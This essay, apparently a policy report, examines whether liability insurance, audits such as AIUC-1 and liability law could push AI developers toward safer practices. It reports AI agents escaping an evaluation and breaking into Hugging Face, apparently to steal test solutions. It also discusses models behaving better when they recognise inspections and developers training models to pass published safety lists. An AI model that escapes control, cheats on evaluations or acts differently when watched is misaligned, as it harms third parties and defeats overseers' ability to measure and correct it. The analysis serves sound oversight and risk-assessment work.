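An insurer could make the developer's own framework a condition of the policy. If the developer then weakened the framework during the policy term without the insurer's agreement, it would risk losing its cover. Unlike the developer's managers, the insurer would gain nothing from an early release and would have to pay if the release went wrong. With an ordinary policy this protection lasts a year at most, and a developer that dislikes the insurer's decision can look for another insurer or set up a captive insurer. The condition might also lead the developer to write a vaguer framework, since every specific promise would give the insurer another reason to refuse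 a claim.

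## How insurers measure a developer's safety

An insurer can reward safety work only if it can tell whether the work makes an accident less likely. In the first section's example, the insurer would need to know that the test cuts the developer's chance of causing a $200 million accident from 4 percent to 2 percent. Insurers can't look those figures up, so they have to estimate them from what the developer says, what auditors and testers find, and what has gone wrong before.

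### Estimating the chance of a loss

A developer's policy may cover several kinds of loss, and the insurer needs an estimate for each. Frequent losses are easier to estimate. Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) advises 1 million customers a year and gives harmful advice to 1 in 10,000 of them. If 5 of those 100 customers bring claims that cost $40,000 on average, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. A tester can estimate the error rate by sending the agent sample questions. According to Trout, insurers already know some of the other figures, such as the cost of an intellectual property lawsuit.

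An insurer can't estimate the chance of a rare accident by counting past ones, because there are too few, so it has to break the accident into steps. Suppose that about ten times a year, a developer's model running unattended has an opportunity to break into another company's systems. It tries in 4 percent of these cases, and the developer's monitoring misses one attempt in ten. The chance of an accident in a year is then about 4 percent (10 × 0.04 × 0.1). If the developer gets the model to try half as often, the chance falls to about 2 percent.

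Testers can measure some of these steps. In 1,000 simulated situations, they should see about 40 attempts before the fix and about 20 after it, which is usually enough to show that the fix helped. They can also check how many attempts the monitoring misses. But any estimate of how often such situations will arise in real use is largely a guess. If the true figure is 30 times a year, the chance of an accident is about 11 percent and the insurer has charged far too little.

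Even then, the fix would cut the chance roughly in half. So an insurer could know what percentage discount to give for a precaution without knowing what the whole policy should cost. This works only if the model behaves in the simulation as it does in real use.

Insurers already model the causes of some losses in this way. Trout lists physics-based models of hurricane damage, network analysis of cyberattacks and catastrophe models for terrorism. Such models usually cost more than statistics on past claims, so insurers tend to build them where a single loss could be very large. They hardly exist yet for the most advanced AI systems. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist acknowledge that sophisticated risk modelling is the critical missing component. Dattani and Kvist founded Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which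 is trying to supply it.

### Questionnaires and audits

The cheapest method is to have the applicant fill out a questionnaire, but honest answers can still mislead. A company may truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication but leave it off the accounts that attackers are most likely to try. A developer could likewise say that it tests for dangerous capabilities before release, whether it spends six weeks on the tests or two days.

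Underwriters may also be too trusting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between their results is at most weak evidence that underwriters are too trusting.

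In an audit, an outsider checks evidence against a written standard, so the insurer does not have to rely on the applicant's word. AIUC publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. The July 2026 version has 51 requirements in six groups, a few of them optional. It accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a filing with the international Financial Stability Board.

| Group | Requirements | Example |
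|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit which data an agent can reach |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders try to manipulate the agent with hostile inputs |
| Safety | 12 | Have outsiders test for harmful outputs at least every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using its tools in unauthorised ways |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does |
| Society | 2 | Implement or document guardrails against catastrophic misuse |

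AIUC illustrates the checks with an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The company has to show which payment tools the agent can use, what limits apply and what records it keeps. An independent tester then tries to get the agent to exceed its authority.

Certification typically takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC first looks for gaps in the applicant's safeguards and helps close them, then attacks the agent in technical tests. An accredited auditor reviews the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. Sensiba, another auditing firm, adds that the auditor must examine the working system's code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns every year.

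This is much more demanding than a questionnaire, but AIUC designed it for agents that businesses have deployed. AIUC warns that assessing the underlying model cannot show whether a particular agent is properly controlled. A certificate for one customer-service agent also reveals little about how the developer trained the model behind it, or what the model did before release. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer was involved.

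The two requirements in the last group relate most closely to the catastrophes Trout worries about most, but as worded, a company can meet them by documenting the guardrails it already has. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society groups, because documents alone can satisfy some of those controls. Zeltser also notes that the applicant chooses both the agent to certify and the auditor, and that auditors compete for repeat business.

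Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. The closest precedent is the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on any certified agent that caused claims. The strength of that reply depends on how much of those claims AIUC would pay itself, and how soon. AIUC collects certification fees now but may not face claims from a rare accident for years, so it could be tempted, like the developers it certifies, to give that risk too little weight.

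The auditors Schellman, Sensiba and BSI also have a commercial interest, since they sell AIUC-1 audits, and their descriptions of the standard are partly advertising. AIUC discloses its own commercial interest in its filing and says that certificates should inform an institution's judgment, not replace it. It also warns that if everyone relies on a few assessors or testing methods, they may all make the same mistakes.

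The market for AI checks has a worse problem without insurers, though, because an assurance firm loses little except reputation if a system it has approved causes harm, whereas an insurer loses money. Trout, Koyejo and their co-authors, who include people from several insurers, cite an estimate of more than 500 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom alone, few if any of them certified by the national accreditation body.

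### Testing, monitoring and incident records

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means attacking a system on purpose to see how it fails. It can reveal differences in safety that a company's size and industry do not. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The models were similar in ability and age, but the results varied widely, apparently because some companies had better safeguards. An insurer covering copyright claims could charge those companies less.

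Trout and colleagues would use test scores in place of missing claims data. The insurer would start with the scores and the amount of use, adjust for the system's design, safeguards and industry, and add a charge for the risk that one fault affects many policyholders at once. It would still have to estimate claim costs from the scores. If one model resists 99 percent of test attacks and another resists 98 percent, the second fails twice as often, but it leads to twice the claim costs only if real attackers use methods similar to those in the test and each failure costs about the same.

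Test results also go out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete unaided doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. An insurer may test a model that can complete one-hour tasks and end up covering one that can complete eight-hour tasks.

Car insurers can monitor customers continuously with devices that record how they drive. In a US study that Trout cites, safer drivers were more likely to accept such a device in exchange for a possible discount, and they became 30 percent safer still once they had it. To monitor AI, Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get data on how a business uses its model, and on its safeguards, from the company that supplies the model.

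That could work well for a bank that uses someone else's model. But when the policyholder is the developer, the data comes from the company the insurer is trying to check. The insurer or an auditor would need its own access to the developer's systems, which developers guard closely. A more modest arrangement would require the developer to report important changes and repeat the relevant tests. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a new assessment of an agent, including a new model version, new tools and wider permissions.

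Monitors also have to choose what to record. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but AIUC warns that this text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. AIUC recommends logging what the agent did, such as which tools it used, what permissions it had and what resulted.

Records of past incidents could show which failures lead to losses. A May 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour by agents from all the major developers, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. An insurer cannot turn that number into a premium without knowing how many times the agents ran, how hard each developer looked for problems and what damage followed. A developer that monitors its agents carefully may report more incidents than a careless one.

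Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their incident data. They argue that pooling should be easier than in cyber insurance, because figures such as error rates do not help attackers or expose anyone's personal details. The data also lose value within months, so an insurer gains less by keeping them secret. Trout and colleagues still expect insurers to hoard data by default, since each hopes to price risks that its rivals cannot.

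### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking and similar incidents, and insurers have been trying to measure that risk for more than two decades. Schwarcz and Wolff consider cyber insurance the best guide to how AI insurance will develop. They say cyber insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' exposure to attacks.

Cyber insurers began with very little data. US companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, which they kept quiet about to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Most early policies therefore covered only data breaches. Congress did not pass a broader reporting law until 2022. Even insurers with years of claims data could not rely on it, because attackers changed their methods. Insurers did not expect the surge of ransomware (attacks that lock a company's files until it pays) in 2019 and 2020,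 and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers could have assessed customers more accurately, but one that insisted on a proper inspection risked losing the sale. Many therefore relied on questionnaires and based premiums on revenue or industry. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that this led customers to believe that security spending mostly benefits the insurer.

Insurers also commonly required encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication without good data on which of these prevented the most losses. Their claims files often did not record which safeguards were in place when an attack succeeded, partly because the lawyers that insurers supplied to oversee the investigations did not want anyone to write down facts that could be used in court.

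Trout, replying to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, accepts much of this history but thinks it stops too early. Cyber insurers now supplement annual questionnaires by continuously scanning customers' systems for weaknesses, often with help from the large cloud companies that host those systems. They have also agreed on some safeguards that they require of every customer, including multi-factor authentication and software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. Trout takes this as proof that insurers can find precautions that stay useful as the technology changes.

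Insurers were slow to spread multi-factor authentication. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could have done so much earlier and made the ransomware surge less severe. They blame competition, because an insurer that requires a safeguard risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't. This supports Schwarcz and Wolff's point about pressure from customers, though Trout and colleagues think that reinsurers and regulators could counter that pressure by insisting on minimum standards.

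### Profitable insurance and safer companies

Trout's main evidence that cyber insurers price risk well is their loss ratios. A loss ratio is the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it collects, and insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 percent. In 2017, the year of the large WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, the ratio for US cyber insurance was only 32.4 percent. It rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and has since returned to its earlier level.

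These figures show that cyber insurance has been profitable, but not that it has made companies safer. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $50 million in claims has the same loss ratio as one that collects $200 million and pays $100 million, even though the second insurer's customers suffered twice the insured damage. By Trout's own standard, a ratio below 40 percent suggests that insurers were charging too much. Insurers had also limited their own losses, as Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers only 28 percent of an insured company's losses in the average breach.

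Neither side bases its case on a direct measurement of whether cyber insurance, or the safeguards it requires, has reduced losses. The closest evidence in Trout's paper is a 2021 study by Talesh and Cunningham, which found that new data and technology had changed how insurers advertise and price their policies but had a minimal and "largely symbolic" effect on what they actually do. Insurers' scanning has spread since that study.

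The effect would be hard to measure. Suppose careful companies suffer two attacks a year per hundred firms and careless ones suffer six. If insurers accept only companies with multi-factor authentication, and the careful ones already had it, insured companies will be attacked at a third the rate of uninsured ones even though the requirement changed nothing. A better study would follow similar companies before and after an insurer imposed the requirement on some of them. It would also have to count attacks on other companies, because a criminal who cannot get into one may try another. Trout acknowledges this problem and a related one, that insurance against ransomware can encourage criminals to demand more.

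The cyber insurance record shows that insurers can stay profitable without measuring each customer's care very well, and that they can eventually agree on a few basic safeguards. It does not establish whether customers suffered fewer losses as a result. Both sides therefore claim more than the record supports, including Schwarcz and Wolff, who think losses mostly did not fall.

### Premiums that ignore care

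Trout also argues that even crude premiums restrain risky expansion. Suppose doubling the number of people who can use a model would add $3 million in profit and $4 million in expected damage. If doubling would also raise the premium by $4 million, the developer will not expand, even if the insurer knows nothing about its safety tests.

That could matter when developers are racing each other, because Trout thinks they then release models too fast and too widely. But insurers would need a measure of size that tracks the danger. Revenue is a poor measure for a developer, because a young company with few customers could train a very dangerous model and pay very little. The number of agents running, or the computing power they use, would probably be better.

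Trout also suggests that crude premiums would give the industry as a whole a stronger incentive to show that its technology is safe. But each developer decides for itself whether to run a test, and it would get back only part of what its test saves. Suppose an insurer charges five similar developers the same rate. If one of them runs the $3.5 million test, the insurer saves $1 million and lowers each premium by $200,000. The developer also saves $3 million on uninsured losses, so it gains $3.2 million in total, which is less than the test costs. If all five ran their tests, each would come out $500,000 ahead, but each would do better still by skipping its own test while the others ran theirs.

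A required safeguard avoids this problem because it applies to every customer. Trout therefore suggests that when premiums cannot reflect how much care a customer takes, insurers could set conditions of cover, such as protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an agent reads.

### How AI differs

AI is in some ways easier to insure than computer networks. Testing attacks on a model costs little, and an insurer could find out fairly quickly whether a safeguard works. Trout and colleagues estimate that it takes about eight months to develop an AI agent, deploy it and learn from its use, compared with about ten years for a car. However, the insurer would have to test the safeguard again for the next model.

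Hackers adapt to defences, but Trout expects less of this with AI, at least where AI systems "aren't scheming against their creators". This exception may be important because a model, unlike a building, might recognise an inspection and behave better than it would in real use. In the earlier example, a fix might reduce break-in attempts from 4 percent to 2 percent in simulations while leaving the real rate at 4 percent. The insurer would then halve the premium even though the risk had not changed, and more simulations of the same kind would only increase its confidence in the wrong estimate.

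Models can also cheat on tests. According to Insurance Business, Hugging Face believes that the agents that broke into its systems were trying to steal the solutions to their evaluation. That evaluation measured ability, but an agent that breaks into another company's systems to get a better score could undermine a safety test too. Insurers could make tests harder to recognise, keep the answers out of the model's reach and compare the results with logs from real use. The logs are especially valuable because they are useful even if the model can tell when it is being tested.

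### Discounts for the wrong thing

Developers can also score well on an insurer's measure without making their models safer. Suppose the insurer cannot judge the developer's six-week test, so it offers the $1 million discount to any developer whose model refuses 95 percent of a published list of harmful requests. A model that has been through the full test and the resulting fixes will meet that standard. But the developer can instead spend $200,000 training its model to refuse the requests on the list, which leaves the chance of an accident at 4 percent.

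| What the developer does | Cost | Discount | Saving on uninsured losses | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Runs the full test | $3.5 million | $1 million | $3 million | $0.5 million |
| Trains the model to pass the list | $0.2 million | $1 million | $0 | $0.8 million |

The developer trains for the list, so the insurer now collects a pure premium of $1 million for a risk that costs it $2 million on average, and the public is no safer. This is worse than no insurance, because an uninsured developer that expected to pay for the whole accident would have run the test, which would have saved it $4 million.

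The insurer can prevent this with an imperfect measure. The full test becomes the better choice if the insurer would catch the developer and withdraw the discount more than 30 percent of the time. Secret questions that change every few months might achieve that. A published standard makes it harder, because applicants need to know how to comply. AIUC-1 combines published requirements with quarterly attacks by testers, which is a reasonable compromise if applicants cannot predict the attacks.

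Box-ticking is a milder version of the same problem. A company writes the policy or appoints the committee that the standard asks for, but doesn't change how it builds or releases models. Some of its managers may believe that the paperwork makes the company safer. An insurer that pays claims should eventually notice, but this could take decades when accidents are rare.

### Less liability without less harm

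Even an accurate estimate of claims may not help the public, because a liability insurer also saves money when victims cannot prove their case. Trout cites research that found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mainly coached those employers on how to avoid being sued.

In cyber insurance, the lawyers who oversee an investigation sometimes stop outside experts from sharing their findings, even with the company that was attacked. This reduces the company's legal risk but keeps it from learning how the attackers got in. Schwarcz and Wolff expect that greater AI liability would lead to more of this secrecy, and to symbolic safeguards that look good in a lawsuit.

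The two sides largely agree about this danger and about requiring companies to disclose more as part of the remedy. Trout says that cyber insurers and their customers returned to preventing harm once breach notification laws made it harder for them to hide incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer this approach to expanding liability because the reports could help both insurers and governments learn which safeguards work. Trout wants clearer and stricter liability as well.

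Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers demand a detailed technical report on the causes of an incident before settling a major claim. A developer would be reluctant to write one if victims could use it in court, and its insurer might be just as reluctant to read it. Both would have less to fear under strict liability, because victims would not need to prove anyone had been careless.

Those who predict that insurers will overcome these problems often stand to gain if others believe them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is largely an AIUC project, although researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and several universities co-wrote it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC also has close ties to companies whose safety it might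 have to judge. Fortune (2025) reports that Kvist, its chief executive, was an early product hire at Anthropic and that Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, which has evaluated models for Anthropic and OpenAI. Their experience should help AIUC understand what a developer's tests can and cannot show, but it is also a reason for an insurer to have someone else check the results.

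## What AI developers are liable for and what cover they can buy

An insurer has no reason to reward a precaution that protects people who could never collect damages, however well it measures a developer's safety. Weil and Arnold compare liability, which charges developers for the harm their systems do, to a carbon price, which charges polluters for what they emit. In both cases the company decides which precautions are worth taking, and lawmakers don't have to agree beforehand on which safeguards work.

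The comparison is weaker on timing. A polluter pays as it emits, but a developer may pay damages years after it skips a test. A premium could bring that cost forward. But an insurer has to estimate the risk to set a premium, and Weil and Arnold reject a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure that risk in advance. They accept that this difficulty may limit what insurance can do.

They also warn against safe harbours, which protect a company from lawsuits if it meets certain requirements. If a state protected every developer that published a safety framework and hired an outside evaluator, a developer that had done both would owe nothing for the $200 million accident in the first section's example. Running the six-week test would then save neither the developer nor its insurer any money.

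### Negligence and strict liability

That test costs $3.5 million and cuts the chance of the accident from 4 to 2 percent. The liability rule determines how much the test saves the developer. The table applies to a developer that has no insurance and could pay the damages in full.

| Rule | Expected liability without the test | Expected liability with the test | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $8 million | $4 million | $4 million |
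| Negligence, if courts consider the test part of reasonable care | $8 million | $0 | $8 million |
| The same, if victims can prove carelessness only 40 percent of the time | $3.2 million | $0 | $3.2 million |
| Negligence, if courts do not expect the test | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A negligence rule can therefore give a stronger incentive than strict liability, or none. A well-informed court would expect the developer to run the test, because the harm it prevents outweighs its cost. But courts also look at what other companies do, and a developer whose rivals test for two days can argue that two days is reasonable. Weil and Arnold note that following recognised best practice already counts as evidence of reasonable care.

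Under a negligence rule, an insurer has reason to check whether the developer follows industry practice and can prove it. But the insurer saves as much if its lawyers halve the victims' chance of winning as it does if the developer halves the chance of an accident.

Under strict liability, the insurer has to assess the developer's accident risk. It would want to know about safeguards that no court has heard of, and about how many agents the developer runs, since even careful operation causes some accidents. But the insurer also pays for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, so the same cover costs more. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for only a subset of AI harms.

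### The law in the United States

In the United States, victims of AI accidents mostly have to rely on ordinary state law on negligence and defective products. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who pays when an autonomous agent causes damage, or how careful its developer has to be. Responsibility is especially unclear when a customer was instructing the developer's model. It should be clearer when a model causes harm during the developer's own tests, because no customer is involved.

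Product liability is nominally strict, but the victim still has to show that the product was defective. In design cases, many courts ask whether a reasonable, safer design was available, a test that overlaps heavily with negligence. Courts also have to decide whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her product claims about the app's design to proceed, but not those about the ideas it expressed. That was an early ruling by one trial court, and other courts can decide differently.

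In most states, a third party who suffers only financial loss usually cannot recover it through negligence or product liability. If an AI agent shut down a cloud company, for example, a shop that lost a week of online sales might collect nothing from the developer. An insurer would leave such losses out when setting the premium, even if they made up most of the damage.

Section 230, part of a 1996 US federal law, largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. The Hindustan Times reports that Moody's Analytics thinks it may protect AI companies less, because they contribute to the content themselves.

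California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) adds little financial pressure. Schwarcz and Wolff report that it limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The penalties apply to breaches of the act, such as failing to follow a published safety framework, and victims can still sue for damages. If the developer in the example had promised the six-week test in its framework, breaking that promise would save it $3.5 million and cost it at most $1 million in penalties.

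### The law in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence. It must also presume one if the victim shows that a defect is likely and the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

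Under these rules, hiding evidence is a poor way for an insurer to save money. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An insurer would therefore have reason to ask whether a developer used the tests available when it released a model.

But the directive covers a narrow set of losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. A company hacked by an AI agent could not claim. The directive also doesn't cover a model that the developer has never put on the market or into service, which excludes many accidents during testing.

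The AI Liability Directive would have helped with some of those cases by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Negligence claims against developers therefore still depend on each country's own law.

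### Federal proposals

Parts of the Trump administration want to rely on existing liability law instead of new safety rules. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think this would work better. Their position is hard to reconcile with how little the courts have settled. Two proposals in Congress would make the law more explicit.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would make a developer liable if it had reason to know that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. This standard is close to negligence, so an insurer would check the safeguards and the results of the developer's own tests. The bill also includes criminal liability,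 and Murphy said that executives could go to prison. A manager might take that risk more seriously than any premium, because insurance cannot protect them from a prison sentence.

The other is the CLAIM Act, a draft from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This would give insurers more reason to care about harm to third parties.

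*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed a broader bill, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws, though the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. If the override extended to ordinary state claims for damages, and victims could not sue under the new federal duty, insurers would have less liability to price than they do now.

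The House's FRONTIER Act originally would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan, one of its sponsors, released a revised outline that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control the next Congress while Trump remains president. There are openings for bipartisan laws, but their scope and timing are uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

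### California's suit against OpenAI

The most prominent test of existing law is California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

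The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

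California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and for creating a public nuisance. It wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the allegations. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties for the two named OpenAI companies would total $400,000. It could count many more violations, such as one for each person OpenAI misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more.

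Insurance will probably not pay those penalties. Under California's Insurance Code (*CA Ins Code Section 533.5*), no policy may cover fines, penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the unfair competition law. The section also restricts insurers' duty to pay for a defence. *No Duty to Defend Claims Brought by California Attorney General* describes an insurer that defended a retail company against such a suit until the attorney general's office objected. The nuisance claim rests on a different law, so a policy might still cover part of that claim.

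Insurance creates no moral hazard for OpenAI with this kind of penalty, but it also gives OpenAI no premium from which to judge beforehand what its testing practices might cost. The suit could affect premiums indirectly, because evidence about what OpenAI knew would help private victims prove negligence. After July, any developer will also find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen agents breaking out of a test.

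### Cover in ordinary business policies

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risk insurers carry is in policies that do not mention AI, according to the Hindustan Times. Insurers call this silent cover. A general liability policy, for example, pays when an accident injures someone or damages property. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the insurer and the customer may disagree about whether that was an accident. Under a policy for professional mistakes, an insurer may also argue that relying on an AI's answer was not a professional service, according to National Law Review.

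Insurers have begun to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has published three exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation from general liability policies. CG 40 48 excludes only defamation and similar harms, and CG 35 08 excludes injury and property damage from separate policies covering products and completed work. CSIS reports that the general liability exclusion took effect on January 1, 2026, and that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year.

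Insurers don't have to use these forms. AIG has permission to use them but told regulators it had no current plans to. Others have written their own exclusions, and W. R. Berkley's would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone could remove cover. The Insurance Services Office is considering further exclusions for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October 2026 that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer excluded AI.

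Counts of exclusions can exaggerate how much cover companies have lost. CSIS reproduces a chart that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of business insurance. Cover is available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for nine and excluded for 90. But one available policy may be enough to cover a risk. Physical injury from faulty AI, for instance, was still insurable under product and general liability policies.

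RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. It finds that misinformation dominates the incidents, while lawsuits cluster around intellectual property. An insurer that based premiums on past lawsuits would therefore mostly reward developers for avoiding copyright claims, and would learn much less about the risk of an agent breaking into other companies' systems. RAND also identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across types of insurance, a risk that makes insurers reluctant to offer high limits.

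### Specialist policies and their buyers

A few insurers cover AI explicitly, usually with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Munich Re's limits are at the top of that range. Its aiSure policy backs promises about how well an AI system will perform, and is available to both AI developers and businesses that run their own systems, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Armilla, another specialist, requires continuing checks on the quality of a customer's model. Testudo sells to medium and large businesses that use generative AI.

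Testudo's policy is "claims-made", which means it covers claims made while the policy is in force. This makes it easier for the insurer to finalize its accounts, but could weaken its incentive to prevent harm that emerges slowly. If a lawsuit takes five years to arrive, the insurer that could have required a safeguard may no longer be the one that pays.

Businesses that use AI far outnumber the companies that train advanced models, and most of the new cover suits the users better. An insurer can spread $50 million policies across many banks and retailers, but it cannot do the same with a handful of developers whose possible losses run into billions. Carrier Management (2026), however, reports that some new policy add-ons serve only developers of AI products. These developers probably include many small companies that build a hiring tool or a customer-service agent on someone else's model,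 and so control their own product but cannot retrain the model underneath.

The distinction matters because an insurer's discount goes to its policyholder. A bank may get a discount by limiting which accounts an AI agent can reach. Its insurer can also ask which model the bank uses and charge less for a safer one, but this affects the developer only if enough customers switch models.

Contracts weaken the connection further. OpenAI's standard business terms, quoted by CSIS, cap what the company owes a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a customer paid $200,000 in that time and a faulty agent cost it $5 million, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. The customer's insurer might pay the rest, but it could not normally recover more from OpenAI than the customer could. Large customers often accept such terms because there are few comparable suppliers.

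Several developers make an exception for intellectual property and promise to pay if someone sues a customer over a model's output. A liability cap in a contract also does not bind people who never signed it. A developer's own liability cover therefore matters most for copyright claims and harm to third parties, which are very different risks to measure.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic can buy

OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report that CSIS cites. That would be enough for the $200 million accident in the example, so a shortage of cover need not stop an insurer from influencing decisions about accidents of that size. But if copyright and chatbot lawsuits draw on the same limit, little may be left for other claims.

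Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is five times OpenAI's reported insurance limit. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the settlement, and CSIS says the company is paying from its own balance sheet. Sellers adds that Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses. These leave the developer with more of the risk than a cap of 12 months' fees does.

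AI developers could not quickly get more cover by spending more. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that nobody sells it. Testudo sells AI insurance and benefits from the impression of unmet demand, but Anthropic describes the market in much the same way.

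CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic, in its listing documents, attributes a possible shortage of cover for a catastrophe to a lack of "sufficient capacity or expertise". Expertise matters as well as capacity because an insurer with unlimited money would still need to know what to charge. Anthropic also said that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. The warning shows that investors should not count on insurance to absorb a disaster, but it does not show that insurers have turned Anthropic down, because a company about to list has a legal reason to disclose every risk it can think of.

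Developers may want a policy even if it is far too small to cover their potential liability. The Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell specialist cover to the major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk. A developer that buys cover for this reason might accept strict conditions, because a policy that is easy to get would provide little reassurance. But it could also look for the least demanding insurer that investors recognise.

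### Whether an exclusion makes companies more careful

An exclusion leaves the whole loss with the company, which can give it a strong incentive to prevent that loss. Whether an exclusion works better than insurance depends on how the insurer would have priced the cover and how the company's managers think. The table shows what the $3.5 million test is worth to three kinds of manager at a developer that expects to pay all the damages it owes. The policy pays $50 million of the $200 million loss.

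| Managers | AI excluded | Covered, flat premium | Covered, $1 million discount as soon as an inspector verifies the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the risk correctly, no present bias | $4 million: run the test | $3 million: skip it | $4 million: run it |
| Judge it correctly, mild present bias (β = 0.85) | $3.4 million: skip it | $2.55 million: skip it | $3.55 million: run it |
| Believe that the accident is half as likely as it is | $2 million: skip it | $1.5 million: skip it | $2.5 million: skip it |

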